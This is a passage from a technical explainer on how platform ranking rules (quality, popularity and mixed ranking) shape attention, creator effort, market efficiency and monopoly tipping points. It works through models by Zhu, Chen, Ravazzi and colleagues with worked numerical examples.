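$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = 2^{\,\frac{r+\alpha+\beta}{1-2r-\alpha-2\beta}}$$

The 2 is the ratio of the two creators' costs. The formula applies only while the denominator of the exponent is positive. Zhu and colleagues don't work through this example, but their update rule gives the following results for r = 0.3 and strengths of 0.1:

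| Policy | Exponent | Attention, A : B | Quality of A | Quality of B | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 63 : 37 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Quality, α = 0.1 | 1.33 | 72 : 28 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Popularity, β = 0.1 | 2 | 80 : 20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Mixed, α = β = 0.1 | 5 | 97 : 3 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Together, strengths of only 0.1 raise A's advantage from less than 2:1 to 32:1. Most of this increase comes from the smaller denominator, which is 0.4 under constant ranking, 0.3 under quality ranking, 0.2 under popularity ranking and 0.1 under mixed ranking. Each reduction of 0.1 has a larger effect as the denominator gets closer to zero.

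The results also depend on how strongly creators respond to attention. If the costs were $q^3$ and $2q^3$, quality would rise only with the square root of attention. A would then get 55% of attention under constant ranking, 57% under quality ranking, 59% under popularity ranking and 62% under mixed ranking. The policies stay in the same order, but the choice between them has little effect on A's share.

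### A quantity the market lowers unintentionally

Zhu and colleagues found a single number, the potential, that summarizes where the market is heading. Nobody in the market calculates it or tries to change it. But the update rule has exactly the form of mirror descent, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function. Each round multiplies every attention share by a factor that depends on the slope of the potential, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. (When creators wait for popularity to settle before they revise their work, quality and mixed ranking add a complication, because the update also depends on the round before.)

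Under constant ranking, the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_j s_j \ln\frac{s_j}{v_j} \;-\; r\sum_j s_j \ln q_j \;+\; r\,H(s) \;+\; r\sum_j \int_0^{q_j}\frac{c_j'(u)}{u}\,du$$

where $q_j$ is the creator's best choice given $s_j$. It has four parts:

- **Fit to visibility.** The first part is zero when users' attention matches the visibility set by the platform, and grows as the two move apart.
- **Quality.** The second falls when users try better items.
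- **Entropy.** The third falls when attention becomes more concentrated, so it pushes the market towards fewer creators.
- **Production cost.** The fourth counts the cost of quality, but gives extra weight to the cost of the first improvements. For example, a creator with a cost of $q^2$ and one with a cost of $4q^3$ both pay 0.0625 for a quality of 0.25. The integral is 0.5 for the first and 0.375 for the second, because the second can make a poor item more cheaply. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a barrier to entry: someone who could make excellent items at a reasonable cost may still fail if mediocre ones are expensive for them.

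Social influence multiplies the last three parts. If r = 0, only the first remains, and attention simply follows visibility. For creators A and B under constant ranking, with r = 0.3, the parts are:

| Part of the potential | Equal attention | Equilibrium (63 : 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to visibility | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Quality | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Entropy | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Production cost | 0.30 | 0.30 |
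| Total | 1.03 | 1.01 |

The market moves away from the platform's equal visibility because the gains in quality and concentration outweigh the loss of fit. Beyond 63%, the loss would exceed the gains.

Popularity ranking replaces r with r + β throughout the potential, as it did when quality was fixed. If r = 0.3, popularity ranking with β = 0.1 therefore leads to the same equilibrium as constant ranking with r = 0.4. At β = −0.3, which cancels users' conformity, A and B would get equal attention despite their different costs, but efficiency would fall to 0.19.

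Quality ranking adds α to the weight of the quality and cost parts, but leaves the weight of the entropy part at r. Zhu and colleagues infer that it is the better policy, because it should raise efficiency without making attention more unequal. In the example, however, quality ranking raises A's share from 63% to 72%.

The reason is that quality itself depends on attention. With a cost of $p_j q_j^2$, the best quality is $s_j/(2p_j)$, and the quality part splits in two:

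$$-\sum_j s_j \ln q_j = H(s) + \sum_j s_j \ln (2p_j)$$

So the quality part contains a second entropy term, and any policy that gives more weight to quality also gives more weight to concentration. The integrals in the cost part always add up to 1, so they have no effect on the outcome. If the platform gives all creators the same base visibility, then lowering the potential amounts to maximizing

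$$(1-2r-\alpha-2\beta)\,H(s) \;-\; (r+\alpha+\beta)\sum_j s_j \ln p_j$$

The first term pushes attention toward an even division, and the second pushes it toward creators with low costs. Quality ranking weakens the first term and strengthens the second. Popularity ranking of the same strength has the same effect on the second term but weakens the first twice as much. Quality ranking therefore increases inequality, but less than popularity ranking does.

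### The simulation with 50 creators

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with 50 creators. Creator $j$'s cost was $p_j q_j^2$, with $p_j$ drawn at random between 0.5 and 5. All creators had the same base visibility, r was 0.3, and α and β were both 0.1. They ran each policy for 1,000 rounds from each of 100 random starting divisions of attention.

Mixed ranking was the most efficient, followed by popularity ranking, quality ranking and constant ranking. Mixed ranking also produced the lowest entropy. Under every policy, efficiency and total spending on production rose from their starting levels, while entropy fell. These measures settled after about 100 rounds, at the same values regardless of the starting point. Several creators kept an audience under all four policies.

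With these costs, a creator's best choice always costs exactly half of the income it brings in, so total spending at equilibrium is half of market efficiency under every policy. The policies therefore rank in the same order by total spending as by efficiency, and the spending results aren't separate evidence for that order.

The update rule gives a sense of the sizes involved. If the 50 values of $p_j$ were evenly spaced between 0.5 and 5, the equilibria would be:

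| Policy | Share of the top creator | Equivalent number of equal creators ($e^H$) | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 45 | 0.01 |
| Quality, α = 0.1 | 10% | 34 | 0.03 |
| Popularity, β = 0.1 | 17% | 22 | 0.05 |
| Mixed, α = β = 0.1 | 48% | 5 | 0.26 |

Under constant ranking, attention is spread almost evenly, but the typical item is so poor that only about one trial in 80 ends in acceptance. Under mixed ranking, one trial in four ends in acceptance, but half of all trials go to a single creator. The mixed-ranking figures depend a good deal on the few creators with the lowest costs, so drawing costs at random could give quite different results.

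### Why quality ranking did better with fixed quality

Zhu and colleagues point out that this order contradicts earlier work with fixed quality, in which quality ranking came first. In the 50-song simulations of *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, quality ranking always led to more downloads than popularity ranking, and its lead grew as r approached 1. When r was 2 and the worst songs had the most attractive titles, popularity ranking led to only about a third as many downloads as quality ranking.

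*Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* found a similar advantage for quality ranking with more realistic tastes. It used 100,000 film ratings from the website MovieLens to estimate the preferences of 100 groups of users, and simulated 300,000 visits to a catalogue of 1,682 films. Quality ranking led to the most acceptances, followed by popularity ranking and then random order. Quality ranking also spread attention more evenly than popularity ranking, and its results varied less across 50 runs.

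Creator adaptation can't be the only reason popularity ranking overtakes quality ranking. In the earlier example with two songs of fixed quality, 0.8 and 0.6, popularity ranking was more efficient than quality ranking of the same strength (0.741 against 0.721).

The simulations with fixed quality differed from the two-sided model in two other ways. First, they sorted items into positions. In the MovieLens simulation, only the top 50 positions had any visibility, so under popularity ranking a good film outside them could not catch up. In the two-sided model, visibility changes smoothly with popularity, and a creator with few acceptances still gets some attention. Second, the simulated visitors arrived one at a time, so early luck could decide which items went to the top. The two-sided model assumes so many users in each round that luck averages out, and popularity depends only on attention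 and quality.

Under these assumptions, popularity ranking avoids its main weakness, which is promoting poor items by accident. At r = 0.3 and β = 0.1, even a large initial lead for creator B fades because A converts more trials into acceptances. A real platform with sorted lists and small audiences would probably behave more like the earlier simulations.

Quality ranking also had an advantage in those simulations because the platform had access to every item's true quality from the start. In the MovieLens simulation, it even had access to each film's quality for each user group.

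Concentration raises efficiency more when creators adapt. When quality is fixed, efficiency can't exceed the quality of the best item, so concentration helps only by directing more people to it. When creators adapt, concentration also improves the leading item. In the two-creator example, A's quality rises from 0.31 under constant ranking to 0.48 under mixed ranking, which accounts for much of the gain in efficiency.

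### Equal strengths are not equal policies

Zhu and colleagues set α and β to the same value, which is another problem for the comparison between quality and popularity ranking. As in the earlier three-song example, the same exponent has more effect on the signal that varies more. Here that signal is popularity, because it is proportional to attention multiplied by quality, and the better creator also gets more attention.

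In the example with β = 0.1, A's item is 8 times as good as B's but 32 times as popular. Popularity ranking therefore makes A $32^{0.1}$, or 1.41, times as visible as B. Quality ranking with α = 1/6 would do exactly the same, since $8^{1/6}$ is also 1.41. The exponent in the formula for attention confirms this:

$$\frac{0.3 + 1/6}{1 - 0.6 - 1/6} = 2$$

So α = 1/6 leads to the same 80:20 split, qualities and efficiency (0.33) as β = 0.1.

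This equivalence also holds with more than two creators. With costs of $p_j q_j^2$ and equal base visibility, attention shares are proportional to $p_j^{-R}$, where R is the exponent in the table of results for A and B. A policy affects the equilibrium only through R, so any two policies with the same R divide attention identically among the creators. Quality ranking with α = 1/6 would therefore have matched popularity ranking in both efficiency and entropy in the 50-creator simulation. The reported order of the policies results from the ranking strengths chosen, not from an advantage of popularity as a signal.

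At r = 0.3, every mix of policies with $3\alpha + 5\beta = 0.5$ gives the same R of 2, as long as the denominator stays positive. For example, α = 1 with β = −0.5 ranks strongly by quality but demotes popular items. Without the demotion, quality ranking at α = 1 would be too strong for the formula to apply.

These combinations approach equilibrium at different speeds, however. Each round multiplies the gap between the current division of attention and the equilibrium (measured in the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's) by $2r+\alpha+2\beta$. This factor is 0.80 for popularity ranking at β = 0.1, 0.77 for quality ranking at α = 1/6, and 0.60 for the combination with α = 1. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that, by choosing α, β and a fixed multiplier for each creator, a platform can shape both the potential and the speed at which the market lowers it.

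For example, a platform that wants A and B to get equal attention could keep constant ranking but give B a base visibility of 55% and A 45%. To calculate these percentages, it would need to know both creators' costs and the strength of social influence. Real platforms observe neither directly, and if a platform used costs to set visibility, a creator would benefit from overstating its own.

### What market efficiency leaves out

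Market efficiency counts only how likely the next user is to accept an item, and in this model that gives it a strong bias towards concentration. With costs of $p_j q_j^2$, it equals

$$\sum_j s_j q_j = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{2p_j}$$

If all creators have the same costs, efficiency is proportional to the sum of squared attention shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index and use to measure concentration. With a cost of $q^2$, fifty creators who share attention equally would each make an item of quality 0.01, while a single creator with all the attention would make an item of quality 0.5. The model includes no benefit from having more creators, so efficiency is always highest when the creator with the lowest costs gets all the attention. Subtracting production costs wouldn't change this, because they are always half of efficiency.

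A monopoly can score well on efficiency even when the weaker creator holds it. If B had all the attention, it would make an item of quality 0.25, half as good as A's would be. Efficiency would then be 0.25, higher than the 0.23 of constant ranking, where A gets most of the attention and both creators stay in business. Few people would prefer a music site with one mediocre artist because of that difference in efficiency.

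The measure also assumes everyone likes the same things. Suppose instead that half the users accept only A's genre and the other half only B's. If the site ranks items the same way for everyone, half of each creator's trials go to users who reject that creator's genre, so both creators halve their quality. Their attention shares stay the same. The table compares this with a site that shows each group only its own genre.

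| Policy | Acceptance rate, A's fans | Acceptance rate, B's fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, same for everyone | 10% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Mixed, α = β = 0.1, same for everyone | 24% | 0.01% | 12% |
| Each group sees its own genre | 25% | 12.5% | 19% |

Mixed ranking doubles the average, but B's fans find almost nothing they like. Matching people with their own genre does better for both groups and divides attention equally. A single ranking for everyone can't achieve this at any strength.

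The MovieLens simulation supports the point, though less strongly. Accounting for users' different tastes raised efficiency under both quality and popularity ranking, but the gains were smaller than the differences between the ranking policies. Films in that simulation had fixed quality, so the result excludes any effect of personalization on what creators make. Zhu and colleagues leave personalized recommendations in the two-sided model to future work.

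### What an advertising-funded platform would choose

Chen and colleagues work out what a platform funded by advertising would do, since it has no particular reason to maximize acceptances or to stick to any of the four formulas. In their model, creators work for attention, and an item's quality is its creator's ability times effort. Each viewer values only one genre, and every item and advertisement takes up the viewer's time.

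Viewers stay only if their feed as a whole is worth their time, and the more they enjoy the content, the more advertising they tolerate. The platform can use all of this goodwill to show advertisements now, or use some of it for the attention subsidies described in the previous section, which lead to better items and so to more goodwill. Unlike in the two-sided model, total attention isn't fixed, because viewers watch more when the feed is better.

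Suppose a site has four genres with a million fans each. A view costs 0.1, and a fan's benefit from an item is on average equal to its quality. A creator who reaches X million people is willing to put in effort of up to √X. If the platform knows everyone's abilities and tastes, the formulas of Chen and colleagues lead to the following policy:

| Creator's ability | Audience |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Nobody |
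| 0.1 to 0.2 | All 1 million fans of the genre |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Rises from 1 million to 4 million |
| Above 0.4 | All 4 million viewers |

A creator with an ability of 0.3 reaches 1 million fans and 1.25 million people who have no interest in the genre. If only the fans saw the item, the creator's effort would be 1, the item's quality would be 0.3, and the fans' total net benefit would be 0.2 million. The larger audience raises effort to 1.5 and quality to 0.45, so the fans' net benefit rises to 0.35 million. The other viewers lose 0.125 million, which leaves a total net benefit of 0.225 million. At 0.1 per view, the platform can turn that benefit into 2.25 million advertising views, compared with 2 million if only the fans saw the item.

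This policy resembles quality ranking more than popularity ranking, because the platform observes quality and doesn't need popularity as a guide. But the quality ranking formula gives some visibility to every creator whose item has some quality, and always gives more to a better item. Under this policy, creators below the attention cliff get no visibility, and those who already reach everyone gain nothing from further ability.

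Attention is also less concentrated than under strong mixed ranking. If abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 10% of creators would reach nobody, but 60% would reach everyone. So many can reach everyone because one creator's audience doesn't reduce another's. If each viewer had a fixed amount of time, the platform would have to choose between those creators, and attention could be much more unequal.

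Advertising doesn't necessarily distort the choice of content. Chen and colleagues prove that if an advertising-funded platform knows everyone's abilities and tastes, and viewing costs are small, the policy it chooses would also be best for viewers on a site without advertisements, including its recommendations to uninterested people. The only difference is that viewers would keep the benefit on the site without advertisements, whereas the advertising-funded platform uses it all up by showing them advertisements.

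In practice, the platform doesn't know how much each viewer values quality. If it showed more advertisements to the viewers who value quality most, they could avoid them by acting like viewers who value it less. The platform therefore can't turn all of their benefit into advertising income, and it ignores the rest when it decides how much attention to give a creator. Chen and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the platform then excludes more creators than the policy that is best for viewers would. No creator gets more attention than under that policy, and some get less. Total quality in each genre is also no higher.

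This makes it harder still for small genres to survive. Under the viewers' ideal policy, a genre survives if its best creator can make an item worth watching for a fan who values quality an average amount. On the advertising-funded platform, the item must be worth watching even for the fan who values quality least. If this fan values quality 20% less than average, and creators' reward is again the square root of their audience, a genre would need about 56% more fans to survive.

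Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a June 2025 draft, which found that such a platform makes viewers spend too much time on it and some creators work too hard. In that version, viewers differed only in their favourite genre, and the platform knew everyone's type. Whether advertising leads to too much or too little attention for creators therefore depends heavily on what the platform knows and on the benchmark used.

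Higher advertising income could make recommendations more relevant if the platform can also pay creators. The platform can't sell the views it uses to motivate creators, so when advertisers pay more, cash becomes a cheaper reward than views. The platform then shows fewer items to people who don't care for them. Chen and colleagues note that regulations limiting targeted advertising make each view less valuable to the platform, which could lead it to reward creators with more unwanted recommendations.

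## Whether attention settles, and on whom

In the simulation with 50 creators, all 100 starting points led to the same division of attention. The ranking strengths in that simulation were small. With stronger ranking, or users who follow the crowd more closely, the same model can behave quite differently. Four outcomes are possible:

- **One equilibrium.** Attention ends up divided in the same way from every start.
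- **Several equilibria.** Attention settles, but the start determines where.
- **Monopoly.** One creator ends up with all the attention. It may be the same creator every time, or whoever had a large enough early lead.
- **Lasting fluctuation.** Attention keeps moving between creators, though its long-run averages may still settle.

A market that fluctuates at first may still settle, as it does in Chujyo and colleagues' model when there are both good and poor items.

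### How a lead feeds on itself

Creators A and B from the previous section have costs of $q^2$ and $2q^2$, so doubling a creator's attention also doubles the quality of the creator's item, and popularity rises fourfold. Users' conformity then multiplies the creator's attention by $4^r$, popularity ranking multiplies it by $4^\beta$, and quality ranking multiplies it by $2^\alpha$. Doubling a lead in one round therefore multiplies the next round's lead by $2^{2r+\alpha+2\beta}$.

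The exponent is easier to follow in logarithms. Let $L = \ln(s_A/s_B)$ and $M = 2r+\alpha+2\beta$. The update rule for attention becomes

$$L_{\text{new}} = M L + (r+\alpha+\beta)\ln 2$$

The last term is A's advantage from having half of B's costs. At equilibrium, $L$ reproduces itself, so $L^* = ML^* + (r+\alpha+\beta)\ln 2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$L_{\text{new}} - L^* = M\,(L - L^*)$$

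If M is between 0 and 1, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks every round, and both creators keep an audience. If M is above 1, the distance grows, and the equilibrium becomes a tipping point between two monopolies. For positive ranking strengths, the market therefore has one stable division of attention when

$$2r + \alpha + 2\beta < 1$$

The strength of popularity ranking counts twice because attention affects popularity twice, directly and through quality. Quality ranking responds only to the second effect.

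When quality is fixed, attention settles if r + β < 1, whatever the value of α. When creators with quadratic costs adapt their quality, r must be below 0.5 for attention to settle, even under constant ranking.

### The general condition

Zhu and colleagues state the condition for any convex cost function. Let $\zeta_j(s)$ be the quality that creator j chooses with attention share s. Under constant ranking, the potential, the quantity that the market unintentionally lowers, is convex if

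$$r\,s\,\zeta_j'(s) + (r-1)\,\zeta_j(s) \le 0$$

for every creator and every share. A convex potential is shaped like a bowl, without separate hollows in which the market could get stuck. Dividing by $\zeta_j(s)$ gives a version that is easier to interpret:

$$\frac{s\,\zeta_j'(s)}{\zeta_j(s)} \le \frac{1-r}{r}$$

The left-hand side is roughly the percentage by which quality rises when attention rises by 1%. In other words, creators must not react too sharply to small gains in attention. At r = 0.3 the limit is 2.3%, and at r = 0.5 it is 1%. If e stands for the left-hand side, the condition for all four policies is

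$$r + \beta + (r+\alpha+\beta)\,e \le 1$$

With a cost proportional to $q^\gamma$, e is 1/(γ − 1). Quadratic costs have e = 1, which gives the limit on M. Cubic costs have e = 0.5, so creators react less and the platform can rank more strongly. At r = 0.3 and α = 1, the left-hand side is 1.6 with quadratic costs but 0.95 with cubic ones. The cubic market therefore has one equilibrium, but attention can still be very unequal. If B's costs are double A's, A gets more than 99.9% of the attention.

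Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for web publishers in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*. A proportional ranking passes each item's score through an "activation function" and divides visibility in proportion to the results. If this function is concave, so that each further gain in score adds less, publishers who use "no-regret" learning reach a stable outcome. These publishers learn from experience and, over time, do about as well on average as they would have with the best single choice in hindsight. The function $q^\alpha$ is concave for α from 0 to 1. Concavity depends only on the ranking function, whereas the condition for the two-sided market also depends on users' conformity and creators' costs. Quality ranking with α = 1 meets the concavity condition but can fail the one for the two-sided market.

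When the condition fails, there can be more than one stable equilibrium, with both musicians keeping some attention in each. Suppose two musicians can make songs of quality 0.1 at home or 0.8 in a studio, and renting the studio is worthwhile only for someone with more than half the attention. (A smooth cost function gives nearly the same result if its marginal cost stays close to 0.5 between those two qualities.) With r = 0.5 and equal visibility, whoever starts slightly ahead rents the studio and ends up with eight times the other's attention, while the other keeps 11% of listeners indefinitely. There are two such equilibria, one with each musician ahead, and the equal split between them is unstable.

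### When the costlier creator wins

At full strength, with α or β equal to 1, ranking can lock in the wrong creator. Take r = 0.3 and the same creators A and B. Under popularity ranking with β = 1, M is 2.6. The tipping point is where B's lead over A equals

$$2^{\,\frac{r+\alpha+\beta}{M-1}} = 2^{\,1.3/1.6} \approx 1.8$$

If B starts with more than about 1.8 times A's attention, or 64% of the total, B ends up with all of it. Under quality ranking with α = 1, M is 1.6 and the tipping point is $2^{1.3/0.6}$, or about 4.5 times A's attention, so B must start with more than about 82% of the total to end up with all of it.

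A start at 2 to 1 falls between the two tipping points:

| Round | B's attention as a multiple of A's, popularity ranking | B's attention as a multiple of A's, quality ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 670 | 0.02 |

B has twice A's attention but also twice A's costs, so their items are equally good. Quality ranking therefore gives them equal visibility, and B keeps only as much of its lead as users' conformity preserves. Popularity ranking gives B twice A's visibility because B has twice as many acceptances.

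This comparison uses equal strengths, which are not equal policies, but the difference here doesn't depend on that choice. Under quality ranking, the exponent at the tipping point is (r + α)/(2r + α − 1), which is above 1 for any r below 1. B's lead must therefore exceed 2 to 1, which means B can win only if its current item is better than A's. Popularity ranking doesn't impose this requirement once r + β is above 1. At a lead of 1.9 to 1, B takes over even though its item is slightly worse than A's.

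Quality ranking isn't a full remedy, because it rewards the better item today, not the creator who would do more with the same audience. For example, if A could make items twice as good as B's with the same audience, but B has five times A's audience, B's item is 2.5 times as good as A's. Quality ranking then makes B's monopoly permanent.

Popularity ranking can have this effect even when users don't follow the crowd. At r = 0 and β = 1, M is 2, and B wins from any lead above 2 to 1. Under quality ranking with α = 1 and r = 0, M is exactly 1, and A wins from every starting point.

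### The threshold at other levels of social influence

Besides r = 0.3, Zhu and colleagues ran their 50-creator simulation with r at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, keeping α and β at 0.1. These settings fall on both sides of the threshold:

| Value of M | Constant | Quality | Popularity | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| r = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| r = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
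| r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

When M is exactly 1, the creator with the lowest costs gains on every rival by a constant factor each round and wins from any starting point. This corresponds to the fixed-quality theorem, where the best item wins at r = 1. With 50 evenly spaced costs, the lowest-cost creator would gain about 9% on the runner-up each round and have thousands of times as much attention after 100 rounds.

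When M is 1.1, as for mixed ranking at r = 0.4, early leads begin to matter. To win, a creator whose costs are 18% above the lowest needs 2.75 times the initial attention of the lowest-cost creator, and one with double the costs needs 64 times as much. Random initial attention should therefore produce different monopolists, mostly from among the few creators with the lowest costs.

Zhu and colleagues report that efficiency, spending and entropy levelled off after about 100 rounds at every value of r. This is compatible with the threshold but barely tests it, because a market also levels off when it ends in a monopoly. A better test is whether entropy falls to zero when M is 1 or more, and whether efficiency differs between runs when M is above 1. The order of the policies by efficiency at r = 0.3 may not hold above the threshold, because efficiency there depends on who happens to win.

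### What the convergence theorems cover

Zhu and colleagues prove that under constant ranking, if r is below 1 and the convexity condition holds strictly, the market converges to the same equilibrium from every start in which all creators have some attention. After T rounds, the potential is above its minimum by at most a constant divided by T. With quadratic costs, the market converges faster than this bound guarantees. At r = 0.3, ten rounds remove more than 99% of the gap in L.

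If the condition fails, they prove local convergence, meaning that a market that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium will reach it, provided the adjustments in each round aren't too large for the shape of the potential nearby. They also show that when the opposite condition holds, a creator's share falls to zero if a rival starts with at least as much attention, has more visibility and makes better items for the same attention. A creator with all these advantages over everyone else becomes a monopolist. The theorem doesn't determine the outcome when advantages are mixed, such as when B has an early lead but A has lower costs.

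These results carry over to popularity ranking, which only replaces r with r + β. They also carry over to quality and mixed ranking if creators revise their work after every batch of users, but not if creators wait until users' choices have settled. The next division of attention then depends on the previous two rounds, and Zhu and colleagues can show only that the process resembles a known optimization method with momentum.

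With quadratic costs, a direct calculation fills this gap. Under quality ranking with creators who wait, the log ratio follows

$$L_{\text{new}} = \left(\alpha + \frac{r}{1-r}\right)L + \frac{\alpha r}{1-r}\,L_{\text{previous}} + \text{constant}$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the market converges from every starting point if and only if they add up to less than 1. This simplifies to 2r + α < 1, the same threshold as before. For other cost functions, the question remains open.

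### Why the pace of creators matters

When creators wait before revising their work, users' choices change more between revisions. In the mathematics of the potential, this lengthens each round's step by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 1.4 at r = 0.3 and 2 at r = 0.5. If the market has several equilibria, a longer step can carry it away from a nearby one and toward another. Waiting can therefore change where attention settles as well as how many rounds it takes to settle.

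This can't happen with only two creators under constant or popularity ranking. A longer step changes the size of B's lead but never moves it across the tipping point, so the threshold is 1.8 to 1 at both paces.

Under quality ranking, two creators are enough. Suppose outside publicity has just given B a lead of 5 to 1, although attention was equal the round before and A's last item was twice as good as B's. With r = 0.3 and α = 1:

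- If creators revise after every batch, B's lead grows from 5 to 5.3, then 5.9, and B ends up with a monopoly.
- If creators wait, B's lead falls from 5 to 2.8, 2.3, 1.4 and 0.7, and A ends up with the monopoly.

In the second case, users' choices settle before the creators revise their items, so the effect of the publicity on popularity wears off. Popularity then depends only on the quality of the new items and the visibility the platform set when A's item was better. B's new item is good because of the publicity, but not good enough to overcome both A's visibility and lower costs.

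### Overcorrection

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a platform could make the market more stable by setting β below 0, which demotes popular items. This works up to a point, but if β is so negative that M falls below −1, each round overshoots the equilibrium by more than the last.

At r = 0.3 and β = −1, for example, M is −1.4. If A and B start with equal attention, A's share goes from 50% to 38%, then 55%, 32%, 64%, 22% and 79%. Eventually almost the whole audience switches between A and B every round, because the ranking always responds to the last round's popularity and always overcorrects.

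If creators revise after every batch, these swings grow when β is below −0.8 at r = 0.3. If they wait, the swings grow when β is below −0.5, regardless of r. Milder demotion still causes swings, but they die out. Creators on a real platform don't all release new work at the same moment, which would probably dampen the swings further.

### A model with chance

The two-sided model leaves out luck, but Ravazzi and colleagues model a limited number of users who each react at random. The creators in their model, called channels, have fixed quality.

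In each step, user u engages with channel i with probability

$$x_{u,i} = w_c\,n_{u,i} + w_p\,\phi_i + w_q\,q_i$$

Here $n_{u,i}$ is the share of u's contacts who engaged with the channel in the last step, weighted by their influence on u. The weights $w_c$, $w_p$ and $w_q$ measure the importance of contacts, popularity and quality. They add up to 1 and can differ between users. A user can engage with several channels at once, or with none.

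Popularity in this model is a channel's share of engagement in the latest step, not its share of all acceptances so far. In Music Lab, download counts were cumulative, so a song could not lose the downloads it already had. In this model, a channel can lose its lead as quickly as users change their minds, so luck continues to matter no matter how old the market is.

If quality has no weight, one channel is certain to end up with a monopoly. Ravazzi and colleagues prove this for networks in which every user can influence every other, directly or through others, and in which contacts and popularity both have some weight. Once all users engage with the same channel and no other, the probability that they engage with it again is $w_c + w_p = 1$, so the monopoly is permanent. Every other state has some chance of leading to a monopoly, so one eventually forms. Any channel with at least one engaged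 user at the start can win.

Without the popularity term, channels wouldn't compete, and several could survive together. The popularity term leaves a single winner because popularity is a share, so one channel can gain it only if others lose it.

### Which channel wins

A channel's chance of winning depends on who supports it as well as on how many do. If all users have the same weights, Ravazzi and colleagues' formula is

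$$P_i = C_i + w_p \times \text{expected sum of } (\phi_i - C_i) \text{ until monopoly}$$

where $C_i$ is the channel's support weighted by its supporters' influence. The starting value of $C_i$ gives the first term. The second adds up, over every step until the end, how far the channel's popularity exceeds or falls short of its weighted support.

Suppose users in group 1 give 8% of their social attention to group 2, while users in group 2 give 42% of theirs to group 1. In the long run, group 1 has 84% of the influence (0.42/0.50), however many members it has. If the 100 people in group 1 all support channel 1 and the 400 people in group 2 all support channel 2, channel 1 has a weighted support of 84% but a popularity of only 20%. The platform counts every engagement equally, so at first the popularity term works against channel 1, even though its supporters have more influence.

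Ravazzi and colleagues also simulated a platform that compensates for such differences in influence by shifting exposure between channels. They gave each of two channels an early lead in a different group and varied the groups' sizes. A small correction reversed which channel was more likely to win when the groups were similar in size, but even the strongest correction they allowed failed to do so when group 1 was much larger.

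### Quality and long spells of dominance

The result changes if every user gives quality at least some weight and no channel's quality is exactly 0 or 1. Each user then always has some chance of engaging with any channel and some chance of ignoring it, so any pattern of engagement can follow any other. Ravazzi and colleagues prove that the market has a unique long-run distribution. Users' attention keeps shifting, but the fraction of time the market spends in each state converges to a value that doesn't depend on where the market started.

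An early lead therefore makes no difference in the very long run, though reaching that point can take a very long time. For 20 users, three channels and a quality weight of 0.1, the paper's upper limit on the time needed is more than $10^{60}$ steps. This limit is extremely loose, and the simulations settled much sooner, but the theorem alone can't be used to estimate how soon the effect of early luck disappears.

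When $w_q$ is small, one channel holds a monopoly or near-monopoly for a long time before another takes over. Such states are called metastable. If channel i has a monopoly, each user skips it in the next step with probability $w_q(1-q_i)$ and engages with rival j with probability $w_q q_j$. The chance that the monopoly breaks is therefore roughly proportional to $w_q$.

Ravazzi and colleagues simulated 20 users and three channels with qualities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Under the model's probabilities, a perfect monopoly of the best channel would last on average 1.1 steps at $w_q = 0.1$, 5.5 steps at 0.01 and 50 steps at 0.001. Dominance lasts longer than this because the leader usually keeps its lead when one user leaves, and the market often returns to the same monopoly. In the simulations, popularity stayed with one channel for longer as $w_q$ fell.

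In these simulations, popularity at $w_q = 0.1$ concentrated most often on channel 2, followed by channel 1. Ravazzi and colleagues describe this as the expected effect of quality, which is puzzling because their settings made channel 3 the best and channel 1 the worst.

The number of users matters as much as the weight of quality. With half a million users and $w_q = 0.001$, about 250 would choose a rival over the best channel in the step after it gained a monopoly, so a perfect monopoly would almost never last a single step. If all users had the same weights and there were enough of them for luck to average out completely, popularity would settle in proportion to quality, at 10%, 40% and 50%. Long spells of dominance by luck are therefore most plausible for small audiences, or perhaps where a few influential users lead the rest.

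### Exploration as a remedy

A platform can break up such spells by giving every channel some exposure regardless of its popularity. Ravazzi and colleagues replace $\phi_i$ in the formula for engagement with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\phi_i + \varepsilon\,d_i$$

where ε is the share of exposure set aside for exploration and $d_i$ is channel i's fixed part of it, which must be above zero. If popularity has some weight for every user, this rules out permanent monopoly even when quality has no weight at all. The typical length of a monopoly becomes proportional to at most $1/(w_q+\varepsilon)$, so exploration can make up for users who pay little attention to quality.

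Their simulated "anti-concentration control" is the same rule with equal parts for all channels. The simulation had 500 users and five channels, with weights of 0.1 for contacts, 0.9 for popularity and 0 for quality. Without exploration, one channel took over. With ε = 0.15, each of the five channels stayed close to 20% throughout the 1,500 steps. Even if one channel had gained a monopoly, about 54 users would have skipped it in the next step.

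This result is easy to achieve because it doesn't require good channels. When quality has no weight, equal exploration moves popularity towards an equal split, whichever channel is best. The platform could favour better channels by choosing unequal values of $d_i$, but it would need to estimate quality to do so.

Exploration also does much less against lock-in when creators adapt. In the example with A and B, r = 0.3 and β = 1, setting aside 20% of visibility for an equal split raises the tipping point only from 1.8 to 1.9. If B's initial lead is larger than that, B still ends up with over 99% of the attention. Even when 50% is set aside, B keeps 88% if it starts with a lead of more than 2.9 to 1. A's guaranteed visibility brings it some attention, but too little to make it worthwhile for A to improve its items, so users keep rejecting them. In the model of Ravazzi and colleagues, a channel's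 quality doesn't fall when it is neglected, so exploration only has to make the channel visible.

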